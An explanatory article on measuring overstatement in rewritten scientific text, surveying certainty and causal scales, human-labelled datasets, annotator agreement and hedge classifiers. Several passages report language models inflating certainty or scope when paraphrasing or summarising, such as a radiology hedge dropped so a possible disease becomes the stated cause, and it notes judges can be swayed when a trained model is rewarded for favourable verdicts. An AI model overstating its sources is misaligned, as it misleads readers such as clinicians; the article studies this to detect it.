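# Automatically Measuring Whether a Text Claims More Than Its Source

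## What it means for a text to claim more than its source

A text overstates its source when it repeats a claim from that source in a stronger form than the source supports. The text can cite the right study and report the right numbers and direction of effect, yet still make the claim sound more certain, present it as causal, extend it to people the source didn't cover, or make the evidence look more settled than it is. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, have built automatic methods to detect such changes.

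Take an invented sentence from a review of five studies:

> Among women over 65, regular walkers appear to have fewer falls, although two of the five studies found no difference.

Here are four rewrites, each of which overstates it in one way.

- **More certain:** Among women over 65, regular walkers have fewer falls, although two of the five studies found no difference.
- **More causal:** Among women over 65, regular walking appears to prevent falls, although two of the five studies found no difference.
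- **Wider in scope:** Among older people, regular walkers appear to have fewer falls, although two of the five studies found no difference.
- **More decisive:** Among women over 65, regular walkers appear to have fewer falls.

None of the four invents a study or alters a number, so a checker that looks only for fabricated facts could easily pass them all.

Concern about such rewrites predates language models. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, found that a third or more of the health press releases from leading UK universities went beyond the papers behind them. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in a paper of the same title, repeated the study on later research. Sumner's team took three to four hours to code each set of paper, press release and news stories. Augenstein (2021),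 in *Determining the Credibility of Science Communication*, proposed automating this work. Language models have since taken over much of the rewriting of scientific papers, news and medical reports, and nobody can check that volume of text by hand.

### The dimensions of overstatement

*Expressed certainty* is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Writers lower it with hedges such as "may", "suggests" or "appears to". *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that a hedge can apply to a number ("approximately 50%"), to how widely a finding applies ("mainly observed for"), or to the probability that the finding holds at all ("possibly associated with"). *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a lost hedge from radiology, in which a report listed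 chronic obstructive pulmonary disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. When the language model Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased the sentence, it stated that the disease was the cause. A clinician who saw only the paraphrase might start treating the patient for the disease.

*Causal strength* is a claim's position on a scale from no relation to direct causation. Sumner and colleagues illustrated their scale with wine. In order of increasing strength, drinking wine "is associated with" increased cancer rates, "is linked to" cancer risk, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it, or "increases" it. Two further levels cover an explicit denial of any relation and no statement at all. Later work often uses four levels: no relation, correlation, conditional causation, and direct causation. Causal strength partly overlaps with certainty, since "might increase"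 ranks below "increases" only because of the hedge. A rewrite that drops "might" therefore increases both causal strength and certainty.

*Scope* is the people, conditions and times to which a claim applies. Augenstein quotes an abstract in which a blindfolded player's rock or scissors gesture predicted an imitative response from the sighted player in rock paper scissors. In the press release, players "subconsciously copy each other's hand shapes", with no restriction to two gestures or to one direction of copying. Often grammar alone widens the scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, look for three signs of wider scope: a generic statement with no quantity attached ("parental warmth is protective") in place of one about the study's participants, a present-tense result in place of a past-tense one, and a recommendation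 in place of a description. The last sign is debatable, because advice is a different kind of statement from a broad description, and Sumner and colleagues coded it separately. Peters and Chin-Yee count it as widening because researchers may have withheld advice for lack of evidence.

*Decisiveness* concerns how settled a question looks, and judging it usually requires several documents. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) study the reports that AI systems write after searching many sources. They call a claim "smoothed" when it draws a conclusion from pooled evidence, some of which supports at least part of the conclusion, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. In one of their examples, an AI-written report favours image generators that treat a picture as a string of tokens over designs centred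 on Stable Diffusion. The report cites a paper in which human raters preferred the token-based model Emu3 to SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model. But a table in the same paper gives Emu3 a lower score than SDXL on an automatic benchmark. A reader who checks the citation will therefore find support for the claim, even though the claim is too strong. The definition of smoothing also covers widened scope, but decisiveness adds disagreement within the evidence, which comparing two sentences cannot reveal unless the source sentence mentions it, as in the walking example.

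These dimensions can change independently, even in opposite directions. Wührl and colleagues open with a paper that reported, quite firmly, a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and dieting and unhealthy weight control among adolescents. In the version for the public, talking to kids about their weight "could" lead to eating disorders. The claim is now causal and covers parents rather than fathers and kids rather than adolescents, but the "could" makes it less certain. A single exaggeration score would have to offset these changes against each other, and it is hard to see what the resulting number would mean.

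Nor do the dimensions seem to be tightly bound together in practice. In Wührl and colleagues' 800 pairs of paper findings and public versions, 146 pairs rose in both certainty and generality, which they describe as frequent co-occurrence. But certainty rose in about a third of all the pairs and generality in about half, so two unrelated shifts would coincide in roughly 130 pairs anyway. On these figures, knowing that a rewrite has become more certain reveals little about whether it has also become broader. (Wührl and colleagues also rate sensationalism, the use of urgent or colloquial wording to stir emotion. It can rise while the claim itself stays exactly where it was.)

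### Truth, fidelity and the model's own confidence

Overstatement, in the sense defined above, concerns only whether the output matches its source. This is easy to confuse with whether the claim is true, or whether the wording matches the confidence of the model that wrote it.

Whether a text has that match with its source is a separate question from whether it is true. Suppose a large trial shows next year that walking prevents falls. The causal rewrite of the invented sentence will then be true, but it will still have overstated a source that reported only a correlation. Conversely, a faithful summary of an exaggerated paper does not overstate its source. Sumner and colleagues used the published paper as their baseline, "which is not to assume that peer reviewed publications are true", and warned that their figures probably understate the real amount of exaggeration, since many papers already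 contain some. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise did not assess whether the original generalizations were warranted. A drawback of this baseline is that a careful rewriter who tones down an overclaiming abstract will be counted as having distorted it. Still, it lets us measure a summary without first settling the science, and people who ask for a summary want to know what the source claims.

The question about confidence concerns the model rather than any document. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that a model should hedge when it is internally unsure and answer plainly when it is not, a property they call *faithful uncertainty*. On their account, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Calibration, a related idea, compares confidence with results. Among answers given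 with 60% confidence, 60% should be correct. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks what Yona and colleagues call *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence.

A model can do well by all of these standards and still misrepresent its source. If it is justifiably confident that walking prevents falls, and writes that it does, its wording matches its confidence but misreports the review. Belem and colleagues tested whether overstatement comes from models strengthening claims they already believe. They asked models how far they supported or opposed each of a set of scientific claims, then compared the answers with the direction and size of the shift in certainty when the same models rewrote the claim. They found no meaningful relationship (a rank correlation of about −0.1, where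 0 means none). This is one experiment, and it relies on models' reports of their own beliefs, but it gives no reason to expect that a model's confidence can be used to measure overstatement.

### Measuring the shift

Belem and colleagues set out the measurement for certainty. Suppose a function c(x) gives the expressed certainty of a text x as a number between 0 and 1. The shift from source to output is then

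δ = c(output) − c(source)

A positive δ is inflation, a negative δ is deflation, and zero means that the output preserved the certainty of the source. Over a whole set of pairs, *certainty distortion* (CD) is the share that shifted either way:

CD = (pairs with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (all pairs)

CD splits into CD-↑, the share of sentences with δ > 0, and CD-↓, the share with δ < 0. If a model rewrites 100 sentences and makes 30 more certain and 15 less certain, CD is 45% and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 2. Both figures are necessary, because a model that inflated 30 sentences and deflated 30 would have a ratio of 1, meaning no overall bias, although it had distorted 60% of the sentences. CD counts shifts without weighing their size, so changing "may" to "might well" adds as much to it as changing "may" to "certainly does".

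The same scheme works for the other dimensions if c(x) stands for another quantity, such as position on the causal scale. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) uses that scale to label a press release as downplaying, matching or exaggerating its paper, depending on whether the release's causal strength is lower than, equal to or higher than the paper's. Only the sign of δ is meaningful here, because nobody has shown that the step from correlation to conditional causation is as large as the step from conditional to direct causation.

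All this assumes that c(x) exists, and there are two practical ways to estimate δ. *Absolute scoring* rates each text alone and subtracts one rating from the other. *Pairwise comparison* judges the two texts together to decide which claims more, so it estimates δ without computing c. Absolute scoring is convenient because a developer can train the scorer on any labelled sentences, not just matched pairs. However, a scorer that outputs fine-grained decimals will almost never give two different sentences exactly the same score, so nearly every pair would count as distorted unless someone sets a threshold for differences that matter. A coarse scorer gives the same score to sentences that plainly differ. Belem and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because, they argue, rating a text without a reference point misses subtle shifts, such as an added "strongly".

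Direct comparison can also often detect differences that separate scores miss when the judgement is about general quality rather than certainty. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, first by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and then by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9%. Where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison nearly always picked one, and 78.5% of those picks were right.

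Pairwise comparison has drawbacks for checking rewrites. Pairwise judges call few ties, which helps when true ties are rare. In Landesberg's main benchmark, the reference scores tied on only 16.1% of comparisons. But a good rewrite *should* tie with its source, so a judge that avoids ties will find distortion where there is none. Pairwise judges are also easier to distract. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave some answers irrelevant features that the judge favoured, which flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but 9% of absolute scores. A rewrite nearly always differs from its source in length and style as well as certainty, and the differences in length and style can distract the judge. This matters most when the writer of the output is rewarded for a favourable verdict, as a model in training is.

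### The statistics of evaluation

Evaluations of these methods often use the same few statistics, and one small example covers most of them. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes two obstetricians, A and C, who each classify the same 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and only C calls the remaining 3 abnormal.

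If we treat C's labels as the truth and A as a detector, *precision* is the share of the cases A flags that are correct. A flagged 6 cases, all correctly, so its precision is 1. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the detector flags. A flagged 6 of 9, so its recall is 0.67. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. Here it is 0.80. When there are several labels, researchers often use *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores of all the labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Plain accuracy can mislead badly. Of Wright and Augenstein's 663 labelled pairs, 406 are labelled "same", so a program that always answered "same" would be right 61% of the time but would never detect an exaggeration.

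*Rank correlation* measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items, whatever numbers they use. Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that both raters order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely. If they agree on 70% of the pairs and disagree on 30%, τ is 0.4. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and a variant called τ-b adjusts for ties. Spearman's ρ serves the same purpose and is an ordinary correlation computed on the ranks.

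*Chance-corrected agreement* is used to compare human annotators with one another. A and C agree on 17 of 20 traces, or 85%, but they would agree on some even if they labelled at random. A calls 30% of the traces abnormal and C calls 45%, so random labelling at those rates would produce agreement 52% of the time. Cohen's *kappa* (κ) divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's *alpha* (α) uses the same idea and also handles more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. Low values also make a detector harder to evaluate, because if two careful people would often label the same pair differently, a detector that disagrees with one person's label has not clearly made a mistake.

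## Human-labelled datasets of exaggeration and how far the labellers agree

Training and testing a detector of overstatement requires examples that people have labelled. The main datasets come from science communication, and several reuse one another's material. For example, a later machine-learning benchmark includes press releases that a team in Cardiff coded by hand for a 2014 medical paper.

### Expert coding of press releases

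Sumner and colleagues gathered 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. For observational studies, their coders placed the main claim of each text on the seven-level causal scale introduced above. In press releases and news stories they looked at the title and the first two sentences, because nearly all such texts put the main claim first. In papers they looked at the abstract and the discussion. If a text made the claim at several strengths, they coded the strongest. This rule can undercount exaggeration in press releases, because a paper that uses "is associated with" throughout except for one "increases" in its discussion gets the top code, and no press release can then be coded as exaggerating it.

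The causal analysis covered 182 press releases, of which 60 (33%) made a stronger causal claim than the paper. The team also found that, among the relevant press releases, 40% went beyond their papers in the advice they gave readers, and 36% did so in describing results from animals or cells as if they applied to people.

Bratton and colleagues repeated the exercise on 348 press releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. Of the 154 about observational research, 27% made a stronger causal claim than the paper. The advice labels were less trustworthy. If a paper links chocolate to lower disease risk but gives no advice, the scheme counts a press release's warning not to eat too much chocolate as exaggerated advice. The replication did not find the earlier link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in the news, and Bratton and colleagues suspect this is partly because of how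 the scheme defines exaggerated advice.

Li, Zhang and Yu turned the 2014 coding into training data in *An NLP Analysis of Exaggerated Claims in Science News* (2017). They took 1,727 claims from the papers, press releases and news stories, dropped the two claims that mentioned no relationship, and merged the coding's remaining six levels into four.

| Original level | Merged level | Claims |
|---|---|---|
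| Explicit denial of a relation | No relationship | 82 |
| Correlation; ambiguous ("linked to") | Correlation | 519 |
| Conditional ("might increase"); "can increase" | Conditional causation | 278 |
| Unconditional ("increases") | Causation | 846 |

They merged the levels to get more even classes, and they cite evidence that science journalists don't seem to distinguish "may cause" from "can cause". As a result, a press release that turns "might" into "can" now counts as matching its paper, though it counts as exaggeration on the original scale. These also may not have been the right levels to merge. Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment in which ordinary readers did not consistently distinguish "might increase", "is linked to" and "is associated with". The four-level scale separates "might increase" from the other two and groups it with "can increase", so a detector that follows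 this scale will flag some changes that many readers would not notice.

### A benchmark of paired sentences

Wright and Augenstein combined the material from both Cardiff studies. They started with 823 pairs, retrieved the original abstracts, and discarded pairs whose abstracts were missing or wrong. That left 663 pairs, each with a conclusion from the abstract and its counterpart from the press release. The experts' codes, converted to the four-level scale, give the causal strength of each side. By that measure, the press release exaggerates the abstract's claim in 144 pairs, matches it in 406 and downplays it in 113. They used 100 pairs for training and 563 for testing. (Their paper also gives the test size as 553, evidently a slip, because the version released by their research group, CopeNLU, as *scientific-exaggeration-detection* has 563 test rows.) The files they distribute include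 the strength of each side as well as the final label, so they can be used to test both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison.

The program that always outputs "same" is 61% accurate on these pairs, but its macro F1 is only 0.25 because its F1 is 0.76 for "same" and zero for the other two labels.

A less visible problem is that the labels were assigned before the sentences were paired. The Cardiff coders judged whole passages and recorded the claims mostly in paraphrase. Wright and Augenstein then searched each text for the sentence whose wording was closest to the paraphrase, and corrected bad matches by hand. Some labels are therefore hard to infer from the paired sentences alone. In one pair from the released dataset, the press release says scientists "have identified the mechanism behind" an inherited form of sight loss, and its strength label is causation. The abstract offers "a mechanistic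 understanding" of the disease along with potential treatment strategies, and its label is conditional causation, so the pair counts as an exaggeration. A careful reader who saw only these sentences could easily judge their claims equally strong, especially as the press release also says treatment "may be possible".

That example comes from laboratory research and is probably not unusual. The two Cardiff studies together analysed causal claims in only 336 press releases about observational studies, so a benchmark of 663 pairs must include many other kinds of study. The abstract and press release for a randomised trial may both properly use causal language. This may be one reason why only 22% of the benchmark pairs exaggerate, compared with 33% and 27% in the original analyses. The merged scale probably lowers the figure too.

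The share of exaggerations also changes over time. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports causal overstatement in 28% of press releases about correlational findings in 2014 and 13% in 2015. The confidence intervals overlap, so the fall may be partly chance, but a change of this size would affect how many of a detector's flags are correct. If a detector caught 70% of exaggerations and wrongly flagged 10% of other press releases, 73% of its flags would be correct at the 2014 rate and about half at the 2015 rate.

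Wright and Augenstein also trained on larger sets of sentences that Yu and colleagues had labelled for causal strength: 3,061 conclusions from abstracts and 2,076 statements from press releases. The press releases are not about the papers the abstracts come from, so the labels can be used to train a model to score single sentences but not to test whether it detects exaggeration.

### Certainty ratings and matched findings

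The main labelled set for certainty also consists of single sentences. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) collected 2,200 findings from paper abstracts and US news articles. They recruited annotators at a US university, trained them for an hour, and kept those whose labels closely matched a reference set. After further practice rounds, the annotators rated on a six-point scale how certain each finding sounded.

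In a separate round, the labellers noted whether each finding expressed certainty or uncertainty about any of six aspects: a number, the extent of something, a probability, the researchers' own interpretation, a condition, or a suggestion for action. For example, the statement that Arctic sea ice is declining by "nearly 13 percent" a decade expresses uncertainty about the number and the extent, but certainty that the decline is happening.

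Most scientific sentences sound certain. In an earlier annotation project that Pei and Jurgens cite, 87% of the labelled data was very certain. They therefore made sure that half of their first 1,000 findings contained a hedge. At least two people rated the certainty of each of these. The annotators then labelled another 1,200 findings independently, and the published totals work out exactly if each of these got one label per task. This second batch includes 200 findings drawn at random, which Pei and Jurgens use to test how a model performs on ordinary text. Only one person, therefore, seems to have labelled each sentence in the most realistic part of the test set. Excluding sentences that were not really findings, the dataset has 1,551 findings with certainty ratings and 1,760 with aspect labels.

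Comparing a reported finding with its source requires first locating the matching sentence in the source. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) built the SPICED dataset for this purpose in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*. It has 6,000 pairs of sentences from medicine, biology, psychology and computer science. Each pair has one sentence from the full text of a paper and one from a news article or tweet about it. Online workers with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field rated 3,600 of the pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). The other 2,400 were scored automatically because a similarity model had scored their sentences as very similar or very different.

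The Scientific Paraphrase and Information Change Dataset (SPICED) gives high scores to pairs of sentences that report the same finding, but does not label whether one exaggerates the other. Its guidelines allow a score of 5 even when the sentences differ in certainty or causal strength. One example pairs a sentence saying that too much sugar "leads to diabetes" with one saying that a link between the two is "likely". An overstatement detector should catch a rewrite that changes the second sentence into the first.

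### Four kinds of change in the same pairs

Wührl and colleagues built their dataset from SPICED. They selected pairs with a score above 4, left out those in which the two sentences were almost identical, and had people label 800 pairs, or 1,600 findings, for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. They recruited online workers with a degree in the relevant field or a closely related one. In pilot studies, labellers agreed very little when they labelled all four properties at once, so the researchers ran a separate task for each property.

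Wührl and colleagues' labellers assigned each finding separately to one of four causality categories: no relation mentioned, an explicit denial of a relation, correlation, or causation. The scheme has no category for conditional causation, and the instructions give "Tiredness might be caused by lack of vitamin D" as an example of causation. Dropping the "might" therefore changes only the certainty label, whereas in Wright and Augenstein's benchmark it counts as exaggerating a causal claim. Wührl and colleagues' scheme separates certainty from causality better, but a model trained on one dataset can fail on the other just because the labels mean different things.

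Labellers again rated each finding on its own for certainty, using four levels from uncertain to certain. For generality, they saw both findings and chose the more general one or called them equal. For sensationalism, they saw four findings at a time and picked the most and least sensational. A finding's score is the share of times they picked it as most sensational minus the share as least sensational, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

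By these labels, the causal relation changed in 54% of pairs and the level of certainty in 60%. The table shows the changes that Wührl and colleagues considered potentially most harmful to readers, and how often findings became less general.

| Change from paper to public version | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation or explicit denial became causation | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
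| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| Clearly more sensational (by over one standard deviation) | 39.6% | 50.6% |

Most changes in the causal label thus did not turn a correlational claim into a causal one, which is the change that worries people. They included causal claims that became correlational, and findings that gained or lost any mention of a relation. Large jumps in certainty were also uncommon. After merging the two middle levels of certainty, Wührl and colleagues found that 13% of uncertain findings became certain and 15% of certain ones became uncertain.

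These percentages don't estimate how often the media distort science in general. The selection excluded near-copies, where little can have changed, and pairs that matched too loosely for a fair comparison. Labelling errors probably inflate the percentages too.

### How far the labellers agree

The projects report agreement in different ways, and the figures vary widely.

| Dataset | Labellers | Agreement |
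|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues | Research team with a detailed protocol | κ = 0.88 |
| Pei and Jurgens | Trained annotators | α = 0.67 for certainty, 0.57 on average for aspects |
| Wright and colleagues | Online workers with relevant degrees | α = 0.52 to 0.57, depending on field |
| Wührl and colleagues | Online workers with relevant degrees | κ = 0.21 for causality, 0.20 for certainty, 0.20 for generality |

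The table supports only rough comparisons, because kappa and alpha are not interchangeable and the tasks differ. Still, a kappa of 0.2 is low. If random labelling would produce 35% agreement, a kappa of 0.2 means that two people agree on 48% of items.

Training and context probably explain much of the gap. Sumner's team spent hours on each set of documents and could read the text surrounding a claim, while Wührl's workers labelled 12 isolated findings in about 13 minutes. Sumner's figure comes from the 27% of papers and press releases that two people coded. It appears to average over a long coding sheet that also covered plain facts such as sample size, so agreement on causal strength alone may have been lower. Bratton's team had two people code everything and then settle their differences, with a third person deciding if necessary. This should give better final labels, but it doesn't measure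 how far an outsider would agree with them.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the expert labels are hard to reproduce. They gave two graduate students about 50 claims of correlation or causation that their classifier had got wrong. Measured against the experts' labels, the students' F1 scores were 0.44 and 0.63. The claims were deliberately hard, but the students were confusing levels that are supposed to be far apart. Li and colleagues attribute most disagreements of this kind to the position of the causal wording in the sentence. A claim may mention one relationship in its main clause and another in a subordinate clause, and the labeller has to decide which one is the finding.

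The instructions given to labellers also affect how far they agree. Wührl and colleagues' guidelines for certainty use "Sunscreen can prevent skin cancer" as an example of *somewhat certain* and "Overconsumption of sugar can cause diabetes" as an example of *somewhat uncertain*. Both sentences hedge with "can", so even a careful worker can't tell which label the word should get.

Measured agreement also depends on the scale and the statistic. In a pilot for SPICED, alpha was 0.21 when workers answered yes or no to whether two sentences discussed the same finding, and 0.45 when they used the five-point scale. Two of the researchers reached 0.73 on the yes-or-no question, but only after long discussion and on a sample that included many obvious mismatches. For certainty, Wührl and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.44 between labellers alongside the kappa of 0.20. Kappa counts *certain*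 versus *somewhat certain* as a full disagreement, while a correlation counts near matches as partial agreement. Labellers seem to agree more on which of two findings sounds more certain than on which label each should get, which is some support for pairwise comparison.

### What noisy labels do to a detector

More training data can partly make up for random labelling errors, because they don't bias a model in any particular direction. Systematic errors are worse. If most labellers read "linked to" as causal, the model will learn to do the same, and its errors will count as correct on a test set from the same labellers.

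Noise in the test labels limits the score a detector can reach. Suppose there are two labels and 20% of the test labels are wrong at random. A perfect detector would then score 80%. A detector that is right 80% of the time would score 68%, made up of the 64% of pairs where it and the label are both right and the 4% where both are wrong. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to 12, and smaller differences between detectors can easily become undetectable in a test set of a few hundred pairs.

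Labelling errors can also make unchanged findings look changed, because Wührl's labellers judged the causality of each finding in a pair separately. Suppose, for illustration, that labellers choose the right one of the four causality categories 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other three. For an unchanged pair, both labels would be right 64% of the time and wrong in the same way about 1% of the time, so the other 35% of unchanged pairs would appear to have changed. Under these assumptions, the observed 54% rate of change would correspond to a true rate of about 37%. The labellers' actual accuracy is unknown, but the reported rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

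Random errors are as likely to push a pair up as down, so the difference between rises and falls is more trustworthy than the total number of changes. Among tweets, 67.4% were more general than the paper and 16.5% were less general, and random errors could not produce such a lopsided result. The evidence that certainty rises is much weaker. If 60% of pairs changed and 33% became more certain, then about 27% became less certain, so the net rise is small. Pei and Jurgens used a model to score 6,586 matched findings and found news slightly less certain than abstracts.

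This is also why the same labels can be good enough for one purpose but not another. Sumner and colleagues showed in simulations that 10% disagreement between coders would not change the study's conclusions about hundreds of press releases. A detector has to judge each press release individually, so errors cannot cancel out as they can across a large sample.

Combining several people's labels makes them more reliable. If labellers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time with three labellers and 84% with five. Averaging ratings helps in a similar way. If two people's certainty ratings correlate at 0.44, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of an average of three people's ratings at about 0.70. A detector that measured certainty perfectly would then correlate at about 0.66 with one person's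 ratings and 0.84 with the average. These figures are approximate because 0.44 is a rank correlation and the calculation treats it as an ordinary one.

Wührl and colleagues collected three labels per finding for causality, certainty and generality, and combined them with MACE, a statistical model that estimates each labeller's competence and weights their labels accordingly. The final labels should therefore be more reliable than a kappa of 0.2 suggests. One labeller's generality judgements have an F1 of 0.42 against another's, while the best model they trained averages 0.47 against the combined labels. But each person labelled only twelve findings, which is not much for estimating competence, and combining labels cannot remove an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by the instructions. A more direct check would be to have a new group label the same findings and compare the combined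 results. Wührl and colleagues did something similar only for the sensationalism scores. They split the judgements in half and scored each half separately, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.44.

Some of the disagreement between labellers may not be error. Wührl and colleagues point out that people can differ over how sensational a finding sounds without either being wrong. The same could be true of a sentence like "the drug can reduce pain", which some readers take as a firm promise and others as a possibility. Developers can't see this disagreement if each sentence has only a single correct label, so it would help if datasets published every labeller's answer alongside the combined one.

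### What the data leave out

The Cardiff data and the benchmark built on them cover only health research, while the later paired sets cover medicine, biology, psychology and computer science. How often certainty rises seems to depend on the field. In Wührl and colleagues' labels, it rose in 43.5% of computer science pairs and about 30% of pairs from each of the other fields. None of these datasets can be used to test how a detector would perform on economics, law or climate science.

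All of these datasets are in English. Bratton and colleagues mention related studies of Dutch press releases and German medical news. The German team had to adapt the causal scale, merging "linked to" with "associated with" after a pilot. Words such as "can" and "may" rarely have exact equivalents in other languages, so translating the labelled sentences might not preserve their labels.

The machine-learning datasets also reduce each document to a single finding. A press release may open with a strong claim and qualify it two sentences later, but the label covers only the opening. Whether a text appears to exaggerate can also depend on which source sentence it is compared with. Wright and colleagues applied trained models to a much larger collection and found that news stories tended to understate findings from abstracts and overstate findings from limitations sections. None of the datasets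 labels decisiveness.

Press officers, journalists and Twitter users wrote the rewrites in these datasets. More recent work covers other material. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2025) released data on a related problem, the fallacies people use to misrepresent scientific publications. Peters and Chin-Yee, Belem and colleagues, and Singha Roy and colleagues all examined text written by language models. RIGOURATE, a system that scores overstatement in research papers, relies on labels produced by language models. A good score on Wright and Augenstein's benchmark is evidence of how well a detector handles press releases from 2011, 2014 and 2015. Language models may overstate in different places and with different words, so a developer who wants to check model-written summaries should first have people label at least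 a sample of them.

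## Classifiers that score how certain a sentence sounds

Absolute scoring needs a program that rates the certainty of a single sentence. Researchers first looked for hedges, and later trained language models on sentences that people had rated. The trained classifiers are much better than a list of words, but they detect lost certainty far more reliably than added certainty.

### Finding hedges

The simplest program checks each sentence against a list of hedge words. It makes mistakes because many of those words have other uses. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I think it's a little odd". "I think" is often a hedge in this sentence, but it may not be if someone has just asked the speaker "So what do *you* think?"

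A competition in 2010 made hedge detection a standard problem in machine learning. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the task, which was to find the words that signal uncertainty, known as cues, and the part of the sentence that each cue affects (its scope, in the linguistic sense). The sentences came from biomedical texts and Wikipedia. As *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) explains, a sentence counted as uncertain if it had at least one cue and as factual if it had none. "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis" was uncertain by this rule. So was a Wikipedia sentence that began "Some people claim", because the definition included opinions without a source. Being vague about who holds an opinion is different from expressing doubt about it, so the labels measured something broader than expressed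 certainty.

Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, trace the progress on the Wikipedia sentences. About 23% of them are uncertain, so labelling every sentence uncertain would give an F1 of about 0.37. The best entry in 2010 used only which words a sentence contained and scored 0.60. A neural network reached 0.68 in 2017, and Katerenchuk and Levitan's own network reached 0.70. They also trained a network on only the sequence of parts of speech in each sentence, without the words themselves, and it still scored 0.56. These systems may therefore owe much of their success to recognising the grammatical pattern of a hedged sentence.

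Later systems do better when the definition of a hedge is explicit. Paige and colleagues used transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon, in which two coders agreed almost perfectly on which words were hedges. A small language model trained on these transcripts found the hedges with an F1 of 0.91. GPT-4o, a leading general-purpose model at the time, scored 0.71 when given three examples. But even a perfect hedge detector would only locate the hedges, not measure how certain the sentence sounds.

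### Why counting hedges is not enough

Pei and Jurgens used a word list to count the hedges in each finding and compared the counts with people's ratings of the findings' certainty. The correlation was 0.55, so the count accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ratings. Three of their sentences show why the correlation isn't higher. One says that jet lag "might be linked" to cancer. It contains one hedge, and people rated it 1.0 on the six-point scale. Another recommends the "apparent receding contact angle" for describing liquid-repellent surfaces, "rather than" a different measure. It contains four listed hedges, but "apparent" is part of a technical term and "rather than" is a comparison, and people rated it 4.0. A third contains no listed hedges, but people rated it 1.5: "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship."

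A word's effect also depends on the words around it. Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, study how a program can tell whether a sentence presents an event as having happened. We infer from "Jo didn't remember to leave" that Jo stayed, but from "Jo didn't remember leaving" that Jo left. The sentences differ only in "to leave" and "leaving", so counting negative or hedging words could not distinguish them.

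Counting hedges is even less suitable for comparing a source with its rewrite. Belem and colleagues had language models paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, and in one case "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". The hedge count stays at one after the first rewrite, even if a radiologist would read "may" as stronger than "could". A list of hedges also leaves out words that strengthen a claim, so the count stays at zero when a rewrite changes "show" to "prove".

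Pei and Jurgens also tried giving each hedge word its own weight. The scores had essentially no correlation with human ratings on their test set (−0.02), largely because most ordinary findings contain no listed hedge and so get the same score. A similar model that used all the words in a sentence reached a correlation of 0.44 on a random sample of findings. This suggests that much of what makes a sentence sound certain comes from words outside hedge lists.

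### Six aspects of certainty

Pei and Jurgens built their best classifiers from SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers. They added an output layer that produces a rating or a set of probabilities, and *fine-tuned* the model, that is, continued its training on their labelled findings.

They trained one model to predict a sentence's overall rating and another to classify each of the six aspects their annotators had labelled. For each aspect, the second model gives the probabilities that the sentence expresses uncertainty about it, expresses certainty about it, or doesn't mention it.

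| Aspect | What the certainty is about | Example of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A specific quantity | "approximately 250 individuals participated" |
| Extent | A proportion, or the size of a change | "mainly composed of agate" |
| Probability | Whether something happens or is associated | "could possibly cure cancer" |
| Framing | The writer's own interpretation | "We suspect A has effects on B" |
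| Condition | Something the finding depends on | "if the medicine can be made shelf-stable" |
| Suggestion | What people should do next | "Patients probably need more medicine" |

The overall model's ratings correlate with human ratings at 0.63 on the full test set and 0.57 on the random sample. The aspect model has an average F1 of 0.66. It does badly at spotting uncertain conditions, which are rare in the training data.

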